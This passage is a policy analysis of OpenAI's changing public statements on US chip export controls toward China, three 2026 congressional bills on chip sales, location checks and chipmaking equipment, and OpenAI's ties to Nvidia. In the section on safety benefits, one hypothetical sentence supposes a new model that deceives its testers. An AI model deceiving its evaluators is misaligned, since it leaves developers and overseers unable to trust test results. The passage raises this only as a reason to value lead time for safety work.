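In the letter, Lehane did not repeat the March request to keep China under strict controls, though he named China several times as a competitor in energy and industrial materials. On chips, he asked for wider tax credits for the companies that supply chip factories, a national reserve of raw semiconductor materials, and more GPUs for the government's classified computing. He mostly asked the government to spend money or remove regulations, so a request for stricter export controls would have been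 out of place.

Readers at the time do not seem to have taken the letter as a statement about chip sales. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout* listed four priorities, covering manufacturing, energy, workers and national security. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to OpenAI about the letter because she suspected the company was preparing to ask for government guarantees for its spending.

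Much of OpenAI's argument about China since the spring had been about energy. *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) describes comments to the working group in which Chan Park, the company's head of policy for the United States and Canada, made outpacing China one of three themes. OpenAI was also willing to back particular energy bills. Lehane told Kratsios that the company had endorsed the SPEED Act, a proposal to shorten environmental reviews. On 20 November, Park wrote to the leaders of the House Natural Resources Committee to support the same bill, giving its number and full title in the subject line (*Support for H.R. 4776*, 2025). A congressional office can quote such a letter in a debate or show it to a doubtful member. OpenAI does not appear to have published anything similar for a chip bill before October 2026.

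OpenAI was also pursuing the other side of its March proposal by selling and building AI abroad. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025) reports that OpenAI was relying on the cloud company Oracle to help it handle chip export rules for its data centres outside the United States. It had explored projects in the United Arab Emirates, Argentina and Norway. Later that autumn, according to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for US leadership in AI as a democratic imperative* (2025), OpenAI joined Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and others in commenting on a Commerce Department programme to promote American AI exports. Anthropic's participation shows that a company can promote AI exports to friendly countries and still campaign for strict controls on China.

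### What OpenAI wrote in 2026

OpenAI talked about China a good deal in early 2026. On 12 February it sent a memo to the House select committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of copying its models through distillation. In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) quotes OpenAI's request that the government work with industry on norms and best practices for preventing this.

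Distillation bears on chip controls because a company short of compute can save some of it by learning from a rival's finished model. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on Beijing, describes distillation as a way around the controls. Neither FDD nor Mahmood reports that OpenAI used the memo to ask for tighter limits on chips. The memo does rule out a general unwillingness to criticise China in front of Congress as an explanation for the company's later reticence.

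By late spring OpenAI had stopped naming China in its main policy papers. Lehane's letter of 26 May to the leaders of both parties, about computing power for the government, referred only to "adversaries". A week later OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page plan for federal regulation of the most capable models. On page eight, under the heading "Protect America's compute advantage", the company wrote that policymakers should "strengthen export controls, close known loopholes" and invest in compute, energy and infrastructure.

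This is a public request for tighter controls, made less than five months before Politico reported that OpenAI had gone quiet. Its main weakness is that it is vague. OpenAI did not say which "known loopholes" it meant. It might have meant the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which BIS had addressed two days earlier, but it might equally have meant rented chips, smuggling or gaps in the limits on chipmaking equipment. OpenAI also did not say whether strengthening the controls meant stopping H200 sales, which BIS had been reviewing case by case since January.

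This stands out because the rest of the paper is quite detailed. OpenAI specified who the head of the government's AI testing centre should report to and what should happen if the centre missed a deadline. It also named state laws in California, New York and Illinois for Congress to build on. OpenAI's announcement of the plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), summarises it in three parts: a national safety framework, a stronger testing centre and a broader resilience plan. Export controls are one item in the resilience plan, and the summary does not mention them.

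Lehane then stopped raising the subject in his major posts. His 15 July post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), discussed testing, audits and the division of work between Washington and the states. He praised a draft federal framework from two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, but did not mention chips, export controls or China.

On 9 September, closer to the defence bill's timetable, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He endorsed four California bills by number, on safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic genes. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and he said it had changed its mind because of recent jumps in AI capability.

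Lehane also listed the main elements of the June plan: testing, cybersecurity, incident reporting, national preparedness and ways to measure how far AI was speeding up its own development. Export controls were no longer on the list. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists similar requests and doesn't mention chips either. Lehane did warn that models developed around the world would increasingly approach the American frontier. Someone who wanted to limit China's access to compute could easily have raised chip controls there.

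### How OpenAI's position changed

| Date and source | Wording on chip controls | China named? | Specific measure or bill backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025, OpenAI | None in its export proposals, which concern models | Yes | None on chips |
| 13 March 2025, Lehane | "strict export controls", which "could" widen | Yes | A revised AI Diffusion Rule; no bill |
| 14 August 2025, Altman, in Asianet Newsable | "My instinct is that doesn't work" | Yes | None |
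| 27 October 2025, Lehane | None on chip sales | Yes, mainly on energy | Export authorisations for safety testing; SPEED Act |
| 12 February 2026, memo described by Mahmood | None reported | Yes | None reported on chips |
| 26 May 2026, Lehane | None | No | None on chips |
| 2 June 2026, OpenAI | "strengthen export controls, close known loopholes" | No | None on chips |
| 15 July 2026, Lehane | None | No | None on chips |
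| 9 September 2026, Lehane | None | No | Four California safety bills |

OpenAI's written position on China did not reverse in substance. "Strengthen" is a stronger request than "continue", but the rules had loosened in the meantime, so by June 2026 a company that only wanted to restore the China controls of March 2025 would have had to ask for tighter rules.

Specificity fell much further. In March 2025 OpenAI named the country, the kinds of chip and the regulation it wanted to change, but fifteen months later it named none of them. The occasion may partly explain this, because in 2025 the White House was collecting proposals and there was a rule to revise, while the 2026 papers were mostly about the safety of AI models. But by mid-2026 Congress was considering three chip bills, so OpenAI again had text it could support, criticise or try to amend. Its endorsements in California show it was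 willing to take sides on individual bills, including ones it had earlier held back from.

The emphasis in OpenAI's documents changed less than press accounts suggest, mainly because the company had written so little about chip sales before. If it pressed for strict limits through much of 2025, it must have done so mostly in meetings and calls, which leave no public text to compare with 2026. In the June plan, OpenAI favoured stronger controls in principle but did not say whether it supported location checks on exported chips, a ban on H200 sales or new limits on chipmaking equipment.

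## The three bills OpenAI was expected to support

Chinese AI developers can buy American chips under licence, rent them abroad, smuggle them, or use chips from Chinese factories. In 2026 three bills in Congress addressed these four routes. The AI OVERWATCH Act covered licensed sales and, in its latest version, rentals. The Chip Security Act targeted smuggling, and the MATCH Act targeted the foreign machines that Chinese chip factories depend on.

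The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved each bill by a wide margin. The letter that three conservative groups sent to House leaders in August, published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), gives the votes:

| Bill | Lead sponsor in the House | Lead sponsors in the Senate | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Brian Mast (Republican) | Jim Banks (Republican), Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) | 42–2, 21 January 2026 |
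| Chip Security Act | Bill Huizenga (Republican) | Tom Cotton (Republican) | 42–0, 26 March 2026 |
| MATCH Act | Michael Baumgartner (Republican) | Pete Ricketts (Republican), Andy Kim (Democrat) | 36–8, 22 April 2026 |

The texts kept changing after those votes. In July, the Senate managers' package for the defence bill included revised versions of all three, according to a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office posted as *Tech* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill that week because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. On 4 December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that congressional leaders had agreed to include the three measures, but Congress had not yet released the final wording.

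### AI OVERWATCH Act: one application, step by step

Under the January 2026 rule, BIS and the other agencies decide whether Nvidia can sell H200s to a Chinese company, and Congress has no part in the decision. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), which Mast introduced ten days after Trump announced the H200 decision, would have given Congress a role.

The bill easily covers the H200, since it applies to any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also applies to chips with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, which includes the H20, whose bandwidth is almost three times that. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) described the bill as covering every chip at or above the H20's level. In March 2025 OpenAI had suggested that controls "could" extend to chips for large-scale inference,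 and the bandwidth threshold would have roughly done that.

Nvidia's application would go through these steps:

1. On the day the bill became law, every existing licence for such sales to China would end.
2. BIS would refuse all new applications until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy on Chinese access to chips.
3. Once BIS was ready to approve the sale, it would send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, naming the buyer, the quantity and the conditions.
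4. The committees would have at least 30 days to look at it. Congress could forbid the sale by passing a joint resolution, which would get priority treatment in both chambers.
5. If Congress did nothing, BIS could issue the licence.

The joint resolution attracted most of the attention, but it would probably have stopped very few sales. A president can veto such a resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. Mast copied the mechanism from the law on arms exports, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s. Khawam notes that none has ultimately blocked a sale.

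The certifications in step 3 would have been harder to meet. BIS would have to certify that it could verify and enforce a guarantee that the buyer had never supported, and would never support, China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. BIS had approved sales to companies that the Pentagon links to China's military, and it is hard to see how an official could sign such a certificate for those companies.

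BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not hurt America's lead over China in installed computing power. Any chip sold to China adds to Chinese computing power, so read literally, this requirement would rule out nearly every sale. An official could argue that 10,000 chips are too few to matter, but would have to give Congress the analysis behind that claim.

Before the committee voted in January, its members added an outright ban on selling the most powerful chips to China. They also lengthened the notice period to 60 days for the summer, when Congress is usually away.

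### How the Senate changed the AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks and Warren introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April, with two more senators from each party. It kept the ban and the 30-day wait but dropped the joint resolution. Congress could still pass a law against a particular sale, but a quick vote would not be guaranteed. The bill also made the certifications stricter by requiring BIS to state that the US government had no information linking the buyer to the Chinese military, and that the sale would not harm national security.

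The version in the July package looks milder. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to certify that a sale of less advanced chips would not:

- undermine the supply of chips to American buyers, or divert factory capacity worldwide;
- break existing controls on who may use the chips and for what;
- help unauthorised parties use the chips remotely.

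The second item matters a lot for Nvidia's application. The April terms would have required BIS to vouch for everything the Chinese buyer had done or would do for the military, while the July terms would have required it only to confirm that the sale complied with existing rules, which it has to do anyway. Banks's office also did not list a certification about installed computing power. The supply test could still be an obstacle in a year when American companies were short of chips, but the January rule already required sellers to certify something similar.

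Banks presented the July text as writing Trump's policy into law, including the terms of the H200 rule. A company could therefore have endorsed the bill without asking Trump to reverse the H200 decision, though Trump's staff still opposed it.

The April version of the bill also included an exemption for American technology companies. A "trusted United States person" could send advanced chips to most countries without a licence, provided it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing capacity in the United States, pass a yearly audit, and be no more than 10 percent owned by entities based in China or other countries of concern. Khawam names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as likely beneficiaries. OpenAI had asked for a similar combination in March 2025. Banks's July list of key provisions does not include the exemption, so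 it may have been dropped.

AI companies were not prominent among the early backers of the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* named three supporters, all advocacy groups.

### The ban on Blackwell-class chips

In the April text, BIS must refuse every application to sell China a chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. This is the same limit as in the January rule, so the ban covers the B200 but not the H200. A lower limit of 4,800 applies to chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026. If Nvidia launched a chip in 2027 with the same TPP as the H200, BIS would have to refuse to license it, although it could still license the H200.

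The lower limit is meant to stop Nvidia from designing chips to fit just under the line, as it did with the H20. The ban has no test for memory bandwidth, so Khawam's claim that future chips "cannot be designed around the rules" is a little too strong. A new chip with the H20's modest TPP and even faster memory would need a licence and notice to Congress, but BIS would not have to refuse it. Such a chip could be very good at running trained models.

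Accounts differ on how long the ban would last. According to the July news report on Banks's site, senators had cut it from two years to 18 months. In December, Eastland wrote that it would last "at least 18 months", while Lau and colleagues described the revised bill as banning the sales permanently.

The April text suggests how these could all describe the same kind of provision. It sets no end date for the ban, but for 24 months after the administration submits its AI strategy, BIS may not change the TPP limits that define a banned chip. After that, BIS can raise the limits if a majority of the agencies on its export policy committee agree, BIS consults Congress 30 days ahead, and the change does not harm national security. The "two-year ban" was probably this 24-month period. If negotiators kept the design but shortened the period to 18 months, the ban would be permanent in that it never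 expires, but certain for only 18 months because BIS could then raise the limits.

In his own summary, Banks says the bill takes Trump's policy and "extends it for 18 months", which sounds like the ban would then end. The April wording suggests an open-ended ban, but only the final text can confirm that. Until then, "at least 18 months" is the safest description.

The six-month difference matters because Trump leaves office in January 2029. If the bill became law in December 2026 and the lock began immediately, a 24-month lock would end in December 2028, a month before he leaves. An 18-month lock would end in June 2028, leaving his administration seven months to loosen the limits. Both end dates would be later if the lock began with the strategy instead.

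The December version also covers rented chips. The earlier texts applied only when someone exported a chip or transferred it to a Chinese company, so they did not cover rentals abroad. Negotiators added language, backed by Republican senator Dave McCormick, to stop Chinese AI companies from renting advanced chips abroad. The BIS rule of November 2026 had already begun to address these rentals, but BIS could repeal it as quickly as it had issued it, and explicit authority from Congress would give the restriction a stronger legal basis.

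### The case against the AI OVERWATCH Act

David Sacks endorsed a social media post that called the bill an assault on the president's authority. That objection is legally weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports only because Congress has delegated that power to them. Congress has taken some of it back before, as with satellites in the 1990s.

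A more serious problem, Khawam argues, is that a fixed ban can outlive the reasons for it. The bill has no waiver, even for emergencies. If Huawei caught up with Blackwell, the ban would cost American companies sales without depriving China of much, and Congress is slow to repeal laws. He would prefer to put the best chips through notice and review as well, with informal talks beforehand so that an administration could quietly drop a sale if Congress objected. But he concedes that this works only if the administration accepts Congress's role, and the bill's drafters had little reason to expect that.

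Supporters reply that Huawei is far from catching up. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), from an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, cites an estimate by Chris McGuire that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. McGuire wants to stop all AI chip sales to China, so the estimate comes from one side of the debate. If it is even roughly right, an 18-month ban is unlikely to become pointless before BIS can revise it.

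McGuire's other estimate concerns the H200, which the bill does not ban. He calculated that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Companies had applied to sell China slightly more chips than that. Mast argued that China's military can use the same compute that enters the country for civilian use. He was speaking at a think-tank event in June, which the Office of Senator Jim Banks posted as *JUST IN* (2026). Banks said at the same event that he hoped the United States would "never send" its AI chips to China, but the bill he put in the defence package three weeks later was much more modest.

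### Chip Security Act: finding out where a chip is

Licences do not stop smugglers, and BIS may never find out that a legal buyer abroad has sent its chips on to China. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required location checks on every controlled AI chip within 180 days and made exporters report any diverted chips.

Huizenga offered a much more elaborate version for the House defence bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. After that, any data-centre AI chip sent abroad, even to a close ally, would need a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to check that nobody has diverted it to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The department could set different requirements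 for different regions and companies.

The mechanism does not have to be electronic. An exporter could satisfy the rule with regular inspections to count the chips in the buyer's data centre. An American company that runs its own data centre abroad could certify that all its chips were still there. The third named option is "ping-based location verification", and the department could approve others.

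A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another, which replies at once. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and nothing the owner does can make them travel faster than light. The time between sending the message and receiving the answer therefore sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Suppose a trusted server in Singapore pings a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, and the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres from the server. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

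A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can delay a reply from Kuala Lumpur until it looks like one from China. An inspector can repeat the test from several servers, since one fast reply is enough to show that the chip isn't in China. But a chip that never replies quickly might be in China or might just have a poor connection.

Smugglers could also cheat by leaving another computer in Malaysia to reply in place of the missing chip. To prevent this, the chip has to sign its replies with a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine, and the method works only as well as that key is protected. The location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. Processors in Kuala Lumpur would pass even if a Chinese developer were renting them, so the bill does not replace the limits on remote access.

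Huizenga's version is less demanding about reporting than the original. The final rule "may" require companies to tell BIS when they cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when someone has tampered with it or faked its location, after allowing reasonable time to fix a fault. BIS could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and user, and could require designers, sellers and others in the supply chain to provide the information. Because these powers are optional, an administration with little interest in enforcement could choose not to use most of them, though it would still have to require some form of check.

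### Can the location checks work?

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Eastland, the software can track where processors are so that the US government can audit them.

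Nvidia's announcement badly weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, because the company would hardly make its customers install software that it expected to fail. But the announcement does not prove that the software would defeat a determined smuggler who owns the building, the network and the computers. Honest customers are easier to track, and the requirement covers only one group of buyers. The policy is also voluntary, so Nvidia could drop it at any time. The bill's supporters can fairly reply that this is a reason to have a law, and that inspections would remain available if the software proved unreliable.

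Security is a better objection. Software that lets an outsider check on a chip gives attackers a new target, and foreign buyers may suspect that Washington can use it to spy on them or switch their chips off. If those worries drove buyers to Chinese suppliers, the United States would lose both the sale and the chance to track the chip. Huizenga's text addresses these concerns by not letting the department use the bill to demand a kill switch, a block on using chips in certain places, or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. Before requiring stronger mechanisms later, the department would have to study their costs, effect on performance and any new vulnerabilities. It could waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and conflicted with national security, but only after showing Congress detailed figures and explaining why its other powers could not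 deal with competition from foreign chips.

The concessions probably help explain the 42–0 vote. The conservative groups' August letter still described the bill as requiring "location verification technology", but an exporter might meet the June version with regular visits and a list of serial numbers. Eastland described the December version as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that negotiators kept an alternative to location tracking.

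OpenAI's March 2025 proposal had already favoured built-in security features for some buyers, so supporting Huizenga's bill would have required only a small change in its position. The bill would have applied some kind of check everywhere, including to data centres OpenAI used in allied countries.

### MATCH Act: the machines that make chips

The other two bills would achieve less if China could make enough good chips itself. Its factories still depend on foreign equipment, especially lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced ones, and Tokyo Electron of Japan makes other essential tools. The United States has persuaded both countries to restrict some sales, but their rules do not always match U.S. rules.

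Baumgartner introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026 with five other Republicans and five Democrats. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, supported the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026).

The bill would restrict equipment in two ways. The first is a ban on supplying certain critical machines to any buyer in China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the original bill named immersion lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light and tools that etch silicon at very low temperatures. An amendment later removed the blanket ban on the etching tools.

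The bill also cuts off particular factories from a much wider range of equipment, parts and services. These factories include every facility run by five leading Chinese chip companies: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). The first approach is easier to enforce, because a machine sold to a permitted Chinese factory can end up in a forbidden one.

### What happens if the allies refuse

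The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) requires American officials to start asking allied governments to adopt matching controls as soon as it becomes law. From that day, they have 60 days to list the machines and factories concerned and 90 days to tell Congress how the talks are going.

At 150 days, the officials must either certify that every allied supplier country has put the controls in place or give Congress a list of those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the allies are taking concrete steps and the delay serves national security. The talks could therefore last up to 240 days. During that time, Chinese factories would have a strong incentive to stockpile machines, as noted in the bill.

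If the talks fail, the United States would apply its own rules to equipment from the countries on the list. It can claim this power because almost every advanced machine contains American parts or depends on American software or technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS treats some foreign goods made with American technology as if they came from the United States. Under the House text, any controlled American content is enough for the rules to apply to a machine. The text also covers foreign machines that contain chips made with American technology, which means nearly all modern machines.

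BIS could not physically stop ASML from shipping machines out of the Netherlands, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that Washington could fine a company that ignored the rules, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. ASML could not easily build its machines without that technology, so the threat is strong. An allied government could get the American rules lifted by adopting equivalent controls, and the act would expire after five years.

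ChinaTalk found that the original Senate bill leaned more toward offering allies incentives than the House bill did. The August letter, however, called the version in the Senate's July package stronger than the one the House committee had approved.

### The change on servicing

Lithography machines need constant maintenance, spare parts and software, often from the manufacturer's own engineers. A ban on servicing would therefore affect the machines China already has. Some would become less accurate or stop working, and Chinese factories could lose production within months, much sooner than under a ban on new sales.

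The House bill as introduced would have required anyone servicing equipment at a listed factory to have a licence, and BIS would have had to refuse it. Negotiators removed the automatic refusal in the version Eastland described in December. ASML and similar companies would still need American permission to service restricted tools, but could get it.

Eastland calls this a small win for the equipment makers. It may be a large one, because it restores the discretion that the original ban would have taken from BIS. Strict officials could refuse every request, with the same effect as the original ban, but officials who wanted good relations with Beijing or The Hague could approve nearly all of them.

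### Cost, allies and rare earths

The MATCH Act received eight no votes in committee, more than the other two bills combined. Most of its costs would fall on foreign companies. ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue, and those sales help fund the research that keeps ASML ahead. Allied governments may also resent an ultimatum from Washington, and China could use the quarrel to pull them away from the United States.

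Supporters answer that the current rules are unfair to American toolmakers, who lose Chinese orders to foreign competitors with looser rules. They add that the restrictions do little for security if a Chinese factory can buy the same kind of machine from someone else. This answer addresses competition between allies but not how China might retaliate.

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. In October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, China responded by announcing sweeping licence rules for rare earths. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year. If the MATCH Act provoked a similar response, carmakers and weapons manufacturers might suffer more than any chip company.

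The best reply is that China would keep this leverage with or without the bill, and that giving way each time would let Beijing veto American export policy. The months of talks would also give Washington and its allies some time to stockpile rare earths, though not enough to open new mines and refineries. The softened servicing rule may also give Beijing less reason to retaliate, since Chinese factories would have less to lose at once.

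## What OpenAI gains from chip controls and how it depends on Nvidia

OpenAI doesn't sell chips or chipmaking equipment, so the three bills would affect it mainly through its competitors and suppliers. Tighter controls would leave Chinese AI developers with less compute and might leave more for American buyers. But supporting the bills would put OpenAI at odds with Nvidia, which supplies it with chips and owns part of it. Nvidia has also agreed to cover up to $105 billion of a landlord's losses if OpenAI stops paying rent on a site in Ohio.

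### What OpenAI could gain

OpenAI charges people and companies to use its models. Chinese developers often publish the weights of theirs, so a company with suitable computers can run one without paying OpenAI. In its quarterly filing of August 2026, Nvidia (2026) described open-source models as "rapidly growing in popularity" and named DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi among the Chinese ones that applications build on. If chip controls left their developers with less compute, new versions would probably arrive later or be less capable. The commercial benefit to OpenAI would come slowly, however, because models that are already public would remain available, and an American company can run Qwen on American chips.

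Chip controls may also leave more supply for OpenAI. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in November that demand still exceeded what the company could make, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia had raised its commitments to buy components and factory capacity from $119 billion in April to $390 billion in October. During a shortage like this, memory and factory time used for an Alibaba chip may be unavailable for one that OpenAI wants.

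OpenAI would gain very little at present from a ban on chip sales to China. Nvidia reported that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, or less than $890 million out of $89 billion. Its sales forecast for the quarter ending in January includes no revenue from data-centre processors in China. A ban would mostly protect OpenAI against a change of policy in Beijing. If the Chinese government let its companies buy all 879,000 chips BIS has approved, American customers might have to wait longer for theirs, despite the certification sellers have to give.

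The safety argument, which OpenAI itself made in November 2026, is that a lead over China gives American developers time to fix safety problems. If a developer is a year ahead and finds that its new model deceives its testers, it can spend six months on the problem and still release first. If it is only two months ahead, the same delay would let a Chinese rival overtake it, and its managers would be under more pressure to release the model anyway. Chip controls that lengthen the lead would make it easier for developers to delay a release for safety reasons.

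This argument has a gap because OpenAI's closest competitors are American. Slowing DeepSeek doesn't stop Anthropic or Google from overtaking OpenAI while it fixes a model. The extra time is useful only if the leading American developers all slow down together, by agreement or because the government makes them. OpenAI might also use a longer lead to build more powerful models sooner. Its September call for mandatory national safety rules would strengthen the argument, since rules that bind every American developer are easier to accept when no foreign rival is close behind. But Lehane didn't connect those rules to chip controls when he proposed them.

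### Does denying chips slow Chinese AI?

All of these benefits depend on chip controls slowing Chinese developers down. Feith estimates Huawei's 2026 chip output at about 1 to 2 percent of the American total, after adjusting for quality. Feith favours tighter controls, but even if the true figure were five times higher, China would be far behind.

Chinese developers also use older purchases, smuggled chips and rented ones, however, so production alone doesn't determine their access to chips. The older controls allowed Moonshot's $150 million lease of Blackwell processors, which the company gave up after BIS restricted rentals. Closing that gap in the rules therefore had an immediate effect on at least one leading developer.

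Nvidia's accounts show why estimates of China's total compute are so uncertain. The company earned $7.9 billion in the quarter to July from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong, almost twice as much as a year earlier, though its licensed H200 shipments were worth less than $890 million. Gaming and workstation chips, some of which Nvidia can still sell freely in China, account for part of the remaining sales of roughly $7 billion, but probably not all, because the division that sells them took in only $7.2 billion worldwide. The rest may not have gone to Chinese AI developers. Nvidia classifies sales by the headquarters of its direct customer, so the total could include chips sold to a Hong Kong server maker that assembles computers for an American cloud company.

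China is much closer to America in AI models than in chip production. OpenAI previewed o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, about four months later. China makes few good chips, so its ability to follow within months might suggest that chips don't matter very much.

The quality of a company's best model is a poor measure of its total compute. Reproducing a result takes less compute than discovering it, because the second developer knows the method works and can skip many failed experiments. It can also learn directly from the first developer's model through distillation, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. And a developer can concentrate its chips on one important training run and still be unable to serve many customers or test many new ideas. A chip shortage might therefore appear in slow service and abandoned projects before it appears in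 test scores.

Alibaba's top AI scientist said that no Chinese company is likely to lead the world within five years, and blamed the lack of compute. This is useful evidence on this point. Chinese companies have some reason to complain about shortages, since complaints may help them get licences, but they have little reason to make such a pessimistic prediction in public.

Scarcity has probably made Chinese engineers more inventive, as some opponents of controls argue. When developers publish efficient methods, though, an American company can apply them to far more chips. Efficiency reduces the harm that a shortage does to Chinese developers, but it doesn't remove the advantage of having more hardware.

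Chip controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, and they seem to have limited its scale more than the quality of its best models. Nobody can measure the effect precisely, because we can't observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. If Chinese developers are only months behind, the lead that controls protect gives American developers time for longer testing, but not for a pause of several years.

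### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia argues that controls help China build a rival chip industry. It told investors in August that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data-centre processors, and that its absence had helped competitors attract more developers and customers. Chips depend on software, and engineers write much of that software for a particular make of chip. Chinese engineers who can't buy from Nvidia learn to use Huawei's processors, report their faults and write programs for them, and their employers' purchases fund Huawei's next design. Huawei could eventually use the improved chips and software to compete with Nvidia in other countries.

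Nvidia also says that controls drive away customers outside China, because some companies redesign their products to avoid American chips so they don't have to worry about licences or future rules. According to the filing, after American legislators proposed mandatory security features in chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. This discouraged buyers even though Congress had passed nothing. Critics of the Chip Security Act can cite this episode.

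TrendForce forecasts that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 to 21 percent. This supports Nvidia's claim that Chinese companies are replacing American chips, but market share doesn't show how many chips anyone made. Suppose Chinese buyers got 660 domestic chips and 340 foreign ones last year. If foreign sales dropped to 175 and domestic production didn't grow, the domestic share would still rise from 66 to 79 percent, and Chinese buyers would get 165 fewer chips.

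The real figures will include some growth in Chinese production, but Chinese factories, which depend on foreign machines, limit Huawei's output more than a lack of customers does. More revenue will help pay for better factories and designs over many years. In the meantime, limits on chipmaking equipment hold production back, and the MATCH Act would tighten them. Nvidia's argument is therefore stronger against controlling chips alone than against controlling both chips and machines.

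Beijing's choices weaken the argument further. Nvidia says Chinese restrictions kept it from selling all the H200s it had permission to ship, as had happened earlier with the H20. A Chinese agency has also endorsed efficiency standards for data centres that could shut out Nvidia's products even if Washington removed every control. China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal well before October 2022, so Huawei would have had government support even without American controls. The controls probably made that support stronger and more urgent, but nobody has shown by how much.

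Nvidia is not a neutral source. It made these comments in the part of the filing where companies list everything that might hurt their business, so the list is long and pessimistic. Its sales figures are more reliable than its predictions about Huawei because it could face legal trouble for misstating facts to investors.

### The first two deals with Nvidia

OpenAI's interest in controls has to be set against its relationship with Nvidia, which became much closer over eleven months:

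| Date | What Nvidia offered | What Nvidia got |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Up to $100 billion of investment, in stages | A plan for OpenAI to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems |
| 27 February 2026 | $30 billion for shares | A stake in OpenAI, and 5 gigawatts of planned capacity on Nvidia systems |
| 17 August 2026 | A guarantee of up to $105 billion for the Ohio site | Near-exclusive supply of AI chips to the site |

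The first was a letter of intent, which usually doesn't bind companies to complete a deal. OpenAI (2025) said Nvidia would invest the money "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". AI companies describe the size of their data centres in gigawatts of electrical power, and OpenAI expected 10 gigawatts to mean millions of chips. If Nvidia had spread its investment evenly, it would have invested $10 billion per gigawatt, and OpenAI would have received the later payments only if it kept installing Nvidia's chips.

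The February deal was smaller but firmer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI raises $110B at $730B valuation, expands AWS and Nvidia partnerships* (2026) reports that Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank each provided $30 billion, and Amazon's cloud business provided the other $50 billion. The valuation rises to $840 billion when the new money is included, so Nvidia's $30 billion would have bought about 3.6 percent of OpenAI if all investors paid the same price. A stake of that size doesn't normally let an investor dictate what a company tells Congress.

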